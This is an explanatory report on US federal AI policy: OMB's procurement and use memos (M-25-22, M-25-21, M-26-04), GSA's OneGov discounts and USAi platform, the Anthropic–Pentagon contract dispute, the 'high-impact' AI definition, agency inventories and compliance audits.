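OMB's memo M-25-22 replaced M-24-18, the Biden administration's memo on buying AI. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after its release, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to renew or extend them after that date. It does not apply to the intelligence agencies, to AI in national security systems, or to common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature. A word processor that suggests spellings is exempt, but the memo probably covers one that an agency buys mainly for its AI.

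Much of the memo is about avoiding "vendor lock-in", where switching suppliers becomes too expensive. Agencies must include contract terms that reduce this risk, such as requiring the vendor to hand over data in a form a competitor could use. If the benefits agency spends two years training a system to sort its letters, it should be able to move that work to another supplier. In a footnote, OMB suggests that agencies could also favour vendors that offer open-source licences and avoid minimum spending requirements or exclusive discounts.

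Under the stricter rule on data, contracts must permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data, or on outputs produced from it, without the agency's explicit consent. The chatbot's vendor could not use claimants' letters to improve its commercial model, but it could use them to train a separate model for the agency alone.

OMB also made it policy to "buy American" and to maximise the use of AI developed and produced in the United States, as far as the law allows. It set no quota. It also did not define American AI, so an agency would have to decide for itself whether a product counts as American if a US company built it on a foreign model.

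OMB strongly encourages performance-based contracts, in which the agency specifies the result it wants and leaves the method to the vendor. The benefits agency might ask for a system that sorts 95% of letters correctly, and tie part of the payment to that figure. When it independently evaluates the system, it must use test data of its own choosing, which the vendor should not be able to see. This makes it harder for the vendor to tune its product to the test. OMB warns agencies to check that performance measures reflect what they need, since a system could sort most letters correctly and still missort the urgent ones.

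The memo gave GSA 100 days to plan public guides to buying AI, and 200 days to build an online repository where agencies could share tools, sample contract clauses and negotiated prices. The repository could help an inexperienced contracting officer, but it is open only to executive-branch agencies, not to the start-ups that Omaar had in mind.

| Request | Who made it | Result in M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
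| Faster FedRAMP approval, with a temporary waiver | Lehane | Left out; agencies must still authorise systems before use |
| More flexible contracting routes | Lehane | Partly met, through performance-based contracts and GSA's guides |
| Standard contract terms written by OMB | Omaar | Partly met; agencies share clauses and should standardise where possible |
| Public notice and comment before adoption | EFF | Left out |
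| Preference for open-source development | EFF | Partly met, as an optional criterion |

M-25-22 comes closest to EFF's main request by requiring agencies to disclose in a solicitation, when practicable, that a planned use is or may become "high-impact", OMB's term for AI that drives decisions about people's rights or safety. Vendors then know what to expect, and members of the public who read solicitations could also learn of the plan, but the requirement gives them no right to comment on it.

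The memo is less focused on speed than Barbaccia's remarks might suggest. It requires agencies to assemble a team from several departments, test proposed products as far as practicable and monitor them afterwards. These steps take time, but they could prevent a more expensive mistake.

### The Action Plan's toolbox and its rule on bias

The Action Plan proposed an "AI procurement toolbox", which GSA would manage in coordination with OMB. Any agency could use it to choose among several models while complying with privacy, data and transparency laws. Agencies could also adapt the models to their own needs and see a catalogue of how other agencies were using AI. The toolbox would go further than the repository in M-25-22 because it would give agencies access to models as well as advice on buying them.

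Under the plan, the government should also contract only with developers of frontier language models who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", a condition absent from M-25-22. The plan includes no test for this. If a chatbot declines to take sides on abortion, one official may consider it neutral and another evasive. The condition could also let officials push models towards their own views in the name of removing bias.

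On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an executive order on "woke" AI that set out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, OMB issued memo M-26-04, which told agencies to write these principles into their contracts for large language models and to obtain basic documentation from vendors. Documents can show what instructions a company gives its model, but they are weaker evidence of how the model answers contested questions.

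### GSA's agreements and shared platform

GSA negotiates government-wide discounts under a programme called OneGov. Its first agreements with the three main AI companies made their products almost free, but two of the companies have since moved to charging for use.

| Product | Introductory price | Terms by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until the end of 2028 |
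| Claude | $1 | 40% off usage |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Introductory offer extended to 28 February 2027 |

The first of the new agreements, with OpenAI, has no access fee or minimum spend (Will 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). GSA reached a similar agreement with Anthropic in October (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has instead extended its original offer twice, most recently in November (Will 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

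The introductory prices made it easy for agencies to try AI, but they could also lead to the lock-in that concerned OMB. Once thousands of employees have built their work around a chatbot, an agency can't easily drop it when the price rises. Wilkinson wrote that agencies were contending with "dependency on promotional pricing". An agency that paid $1 for a year also knew its costs in advance. When it is charged by use, a few heavy users can run up most of the bill, and one team's document-reading project may consume the annual budget.

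Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists some protections in the agreement: GSA's own terms for safeguarding government data, most-favoured pricing, a review after one year, and a requirement that OpenAI report usage and savings. The agreement also sets no minimum spend. Together, these terms are close to what M-25-22 recommends.

GSA credits OneGov's AI tools with $1.4 billion in savings for about 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 each. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what GSA compared the prices with. If GSA used list prices, the figure overstates the savings, because agencies would probably not have bought that many licences at full price.

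GSA's shared platform, USAi, is the closest thing to the Action Plan's toolbox. It opened in August 2025, weeks after the plan, so GSA had presumably been building it already. Agencies can use it to try models from several companies while GSA handles the purchasing and testing. Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, said agencies had been "solving the same problems over and over" in separate pilots (Bracken 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). He also said that USAi spares agencies authorisation processes that take months.

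USAi was free for its first year. In September 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported that agencies would now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage. Small agencies will have to weigh that fee against doing the work themselves. For those that stay, a shared platform should make it easier to switch between models, which helps protect against lock-in.

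### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most serious dispute over contract terms was about what the government could do with a model after buying it. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon threatened to blacklist the company. A judge later ruled that the administration's attempts to punish and ban Anthropic were unlawful, FedScoop's Madison Alder reported. In October Wilkinson wrote that the legal battle was ongoing, though Anthropic's relations with other parts of the government appeared solid.

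The Pentagon is reasonably concerned about letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. But a company can also decline to sell a product for uses it considers dangerous, and the government can then buy from someone else. M-25-22 offers little help with this conflict because it excludes AI for national security systems. Its contract terms mostly limit what vendors can do with the government's data, and there is little in them about how far vendors can limit the government's use of their models.

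## Rules for using AI in government: memo M-25-21 and high-impact AI

M-25-21, the other OMB memo of April 2025, sets the rules for using AI tools once an agency has them. Most uses face few restrictions, but agencies must take extra precautions when AI drives decisions about people's rights or safety. In their March comments to OSTP, Anthropic and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, encouraged agencies to use AI but disagreed about what should come first.

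### Two starting points

Anthropic (2025) proposed that the administration find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add suitable AI to it. This covers most office work, and Anthropic said it would in effect give every government worker an AI assistant. It expected the search to reveal obstacles to adoption, and wanted OMB to work with Congress to remove them. It also wanted the government to identify large programmes where the public would notice the difference, such as tax processing and the backlogs at the Social Security Administration. Anthropic sells AI assistants, so it stood to gain from these proposals.

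CDT (2025) agreed that AI could improve customer service, reduce paperwork and help prevent fraud. But it warned that agencies could waste money on "snake oil" tools, and that errors could cost people their benefits or make them targets of law enforcement. One article it cited described a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. CDT asked for six safeguards:

- an assessment of the risks of each use
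- testing before and after deployment
- central oversight, including a Chief AI Officer in each agency
- protection of privacy and security
- consultation with the public
- disclosure of how agencies use AI, with notice and a right of appeal for people affected by high-risk uses

An agency might want a tool that summarises medical files for disability claims. Under Anthropic's proposal, this tool would be an obvious candidate because staff spend hours reading those files. CDT would first have the agency ask what happens if a summary leaves out a diagnosis, and test the tool on old claims. Anthropic wanted faster purchasing to keep "rigorous security and reliability standards", but did not explain how to tell a useful check from a needless barrier.

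CDT's sequence is better for disability claims, since someone wrongly refused may go months without income before anyone finds the error. It need not delay most of what Anthropic wanted, because CDT distinguished copy-editing a report from helping to decide on benefits and reserved its stricter safeguards for high-risk uses.

### Officers, boards and deadlines

M-25-21, or OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10. It applies to independent regulators as well as ordinary departments, but not to AI in national security systems. OMB set most of its deadlines in days from 3 April 2025, which gives these dates:

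| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Every agency | Name a Chief AI Officer |
| 2 July 2025 | Large agencies | Convene an AI governance board |
| 2 July 2025 | OMB | Convene a council of Chief AI Officers |
| 30 September 2025 | Large agencies | Publish an AI strategy |
| 30 September 2025 | Every agency | Publish a plan for complying with the memo |
| 29 December 2025 | Every agency | Write a generative AI policy; update policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy |
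| 3 April 2026 | Every agency outside the intelligence community | Apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI, or stop using it |

The "large agencies" are the roughly two dozen covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, including the cabinet departments. Their strategies must identify barriers to using AI and include plans to remove them. The generative AI policies must set out acceptable uses and safeguards for tools such as chatbots.

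The Chief AI Officer must both promote AI and oversee its risks. Someone whose job is to increase the use of AI may hesitate to require extra work for a popular tool. The governance board offers some protection against this, because a deputy secretary or equivalent chairs it and its members must include people responsible for privacy, civil rights and legal advice.

### What makes AI high-impact

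OMB's definition has two parts. The AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
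- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for their actions. These include medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country, hiring federal workers, and ruling on applications for benefits or loans. An agency can decide that a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition, but an official must explain the decision in writing to the Chief AI Officer, who can overrule it at any time.

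M-25-21 does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, because OMB does not count it as AI. The memo therefore offers no protection when a badly written rule wrongly denies someone a benefit.

High-impact AI triggers seven minimum practices. For a tool that decides benefit claims, they might work like this:

| Practice | What the agency might do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run the tool on old claims and compare its answers with the correct ones |
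| Impact assessment | Record the tool's purpose, data, costs and effects on rights; have an uninvolved colleague review this; have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Check whether errors increase after the vendor updates the model |
| Training | Teach caseworkers what the output means and where the tool tends to fail |
| Human oversight | Let staff stop the tool or reverse its decisions |
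| Appeal | Offer refused claimants a prompt review by a person |
| Feedback | Let claimants and staff report problems |

OMB softened several of the seven practices. For example, agencies must offer an appeal "when appropriate" and monitor "where feasible". None of the practices requires the agency to tell a claimant that AI was involved. This weakens the right of appeal, since a claimant who doesn't know about the tool can't argue that it misread her file.

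### Waivers and pilots

A Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing that a practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. The National Archives has limited waivers to "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

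Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible.

It is easier for an agency to decide that a tool is not high-impact than to get a waiver. That decision also needs a written explanation and a public summary, but it doesn't expire after a year, and OMB sees the details only if it asks. Agencies therefore have a reason to argue that a tool falls outside the definition before they ask for a waiver.

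### Applying "principal basis" to three tools

The first tool copy-edits an agency's annual report. It may introduce mistakes, but nobody's benefits depend on its output, so it is not high-impact. The third tool approves or refuses benefit claims by itself. It is clearly high-impact, and would still be if a supervisor signed every refusal without reading the file, because OMB states that human oversight alone does not take a use outside the definition.

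The second tool ranks claims for a caseworker, who makes the decisions. Ruling on claims is on OMB's list, but the presumption applies only if the ranking is a principal basis for the ruling. Because OMB wrote "a" and not "the" principal basis, the ranking can qualify even if it is only one of several main reasons. OMB gave no method for deciding how much influence is enough.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies how to judge whether an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. They should look for what "in fact supplies the justification" for the decision (*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, 2026). The output is generally not a principal basis if an official reviews the applicant's documents, reaches an independent conclusion and can justify it from those documents, but it is if the official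 merely approves the output. When AI scores applicants, the official must also be able to trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers.

By this test, the ranking tool is not high-impact if the caseworker reads each file in full and records her own reasons. But an agency may struggle to tell whether she does. A caseworker who agrees with the tool 99% of the time could be checking carefully or hardly at all, and her written reasons might look the same either way.

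A ranking also affects people whose files the caseworker hasn't opened. If she has time for 50 of 1,000 claims this week, her careful review of those 50 doesn't help the claimant ranked 900th. He is waiting because of the ranking, and a long enough wait for a benefit is a material effect. An agency should treat the tool as high-impact if it determines who gets a review or how soon.

Critics think the phrase is too narrow. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT, who welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that AI could assess and recommend candidates without triggering the minimum practices. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover a tool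 that only transcribes a claimant's interview. That might be acceptable, because the high-impact label requires safeguards and is not a ban, as OPM reminded agencies. Too broad a definition would create extra paperwork for agencies, but claimants would bear the tool's mistakes if the definition were too narrow.

Agencies have been inconsistent in deciding which AI uses are high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that two parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) classified similar uses differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection classified such uses as high-impact, while noting that the output was not the sole basis. Two offices in the Justice Department also disagreed about what appears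 to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend.

### How much OMB changed

In the Action Plan, the White House wrote that OMB had already helped agencies adopt AI by reducing "onerous rules" from the Biden administration. But two months earlier, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, had argued that OMB left Biden's system mostly in place. OMB kept the Chief AI Officers, governance boards, council and inventories, as well as testing, impact assessments, monitoring and waivers. It merged the old "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one.

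The test's "principal basis" wording had already appeared in the definition of rights-impacting AI in M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. But that memo's presumptions also covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, a standard the ranking tool would meet more easily.

M-25-21 removed some protections. Agencies no longer have to notify people when AI leads to an adverse decision about them, or let them choose a human alternative where practicable, as OMB's old memo required. M-25-21 also moved the deadline for agencies to comply from December 2024 to April 2026.

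Brookings is right about the continuity in structure, and most agencies could keep the offices and procedures they had built. The White House is right that OMB reduced the rules, but some of the rules it removed protected the public. M-25-21 includes much of what CDT requested because most of it was already government policy when CDT wrote its comment.

### The Action Plan's measures

Several of the plan's recommendations on government use built on M-25-21. The White House wanted to formalise the Chief AI Officer Council as the main place where agencies coordinate on adoption, but OMB had already set a 2 July deadline for creating it, three weeks before the plan came out. The plan added links with other councils, such as those for privacy and personnel. It also proposed a GSA-led programme to transfer AI tools and uses between agencies. M-25-21 already required agencies to share the AI code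 they had commissioned or written, with some exceptions, so the programme would mainly help them do so.

A talent exchange would lend data scientists and software engineers to agencies that need them. This could help a small agency finish a project, but it would not increase the total number of specialists. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings in 2024 that mentioned AI skills, but only 160 listings from the start of 2025 to March 2026 for full-time roles that required them. The administration has launched the U.S. Tech Force, which recruits technologists for two-year terms.

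In its most ambitious measure, which is close to Anthropic's proposal, the White House wanted agencies to give all employees whose work could benefit access to frontier language models and training in their use, as far as practicable. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that by the end of 2025 more than three quarters of large agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. That is substantial progress on access, but 10,000 people is a small part of a department like Veterans Affairs, and the figure does not show how many employees received training or found the chatbot useful.

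The plan would also have OMB bring together agencies that serve many people so they can pilot AI in public services. M-25-21's exemption could let these pilots start quickly, but an agency that tried a benefits tool in one office would have to apply the minimum practices before extending it nationwide.

The White House recommended that the Defense Department list the workflows that AI should automate first. Once AI could do a workflow successfully, the department should switch that workflow to AI permanently as soon as practicable.

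### What the inventories count

Federal agencies reported 2,133 uses of AI in their 2024 inventories and 3,611 in 2025, an increase of 69%. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105% because it starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, probably an earlier, incomplete count. Of the 2025 uses, 445 (12.3%) were high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. The equivalent share in 2024, under the Biden administration's categories, was 16.5%.

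Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which accounted for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to include research and development uses and had not changed its strategy or actual use very much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

A count of uses also doesn't show their scale. A chatbot for 10,000 employees and a program that one scientist runs twice a year can each count as one entry. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages as separate uses. The total also includes plans and abandoned projects. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611.

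The inventories also leave out important uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to report theirs, and other agencies can omit national security uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in consolidated form instead of listing every use. Brookings notes that AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, is missing too. CDT had expressed "deep alarm" about reports that DOGE was using AI to help decide on layoffs and spending cuts.

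Even a complete inventory would not show whether AI had improved a service. To show that, an agency would need to publish results from before and after it introduced the tool, such as how long claims took and how many decisions it reversed on appeal.

### Compliance and audits

Some agencies missed the September 2025 deadline for compliance plans and AI strategies. After it passed, FedScoop found about 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies. Agencies had more trouble with the minimum practices, which were due on 3 April 2026. Brookings found that the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. Agencies may have run tests that they didn't report, but the public has no easy way to check other than the inventories.

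FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress around the time of the deadline and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrawn four others from deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. The Energy Department relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact. Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and DHS, had neither published an update nor answered FedScoop's questions.

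Waivers were very rare. FedScoop identified one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department waived independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Agencies listed 110 other uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Some of these decisions are surely correct, but one would expect this imbalance if agencies find it easier to avoid the label than to request a waiver. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. About 85% of those in the old high-risk categories kept a high-impact label, while agencies downgraded 32, more than half of them on "principal basis" grounds.

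DHS has attracted the most criticism. Its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a database, a use that DHS labels high-impact. FedScoop reported that the department posted its updated inventory months after the April deadline. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. Disclosure is also a problem elsewhere in law enforcement. According to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory* page, the FBI's top AI official said the bureau had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory. Some of these uses may be exempt from reporting or newer than the inventory.

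The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has found similar gaps. Before M-25-21 existed, it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including that 15 of them correct or complete their inventories. According to Brookings, a more recent GAO report found that OMB's guidance on AI did not fully address privacy, including the protection of sensitive data.

In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found that the agency still needed an AI governance board, more than a year after OMB's deadline. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency also needed a generative AI strategy and a better way of classifying high-impact uses. The SBA had identified no high-impact uses in its inventory, but this is weak evidence that it has none, given the inspector general's findings.
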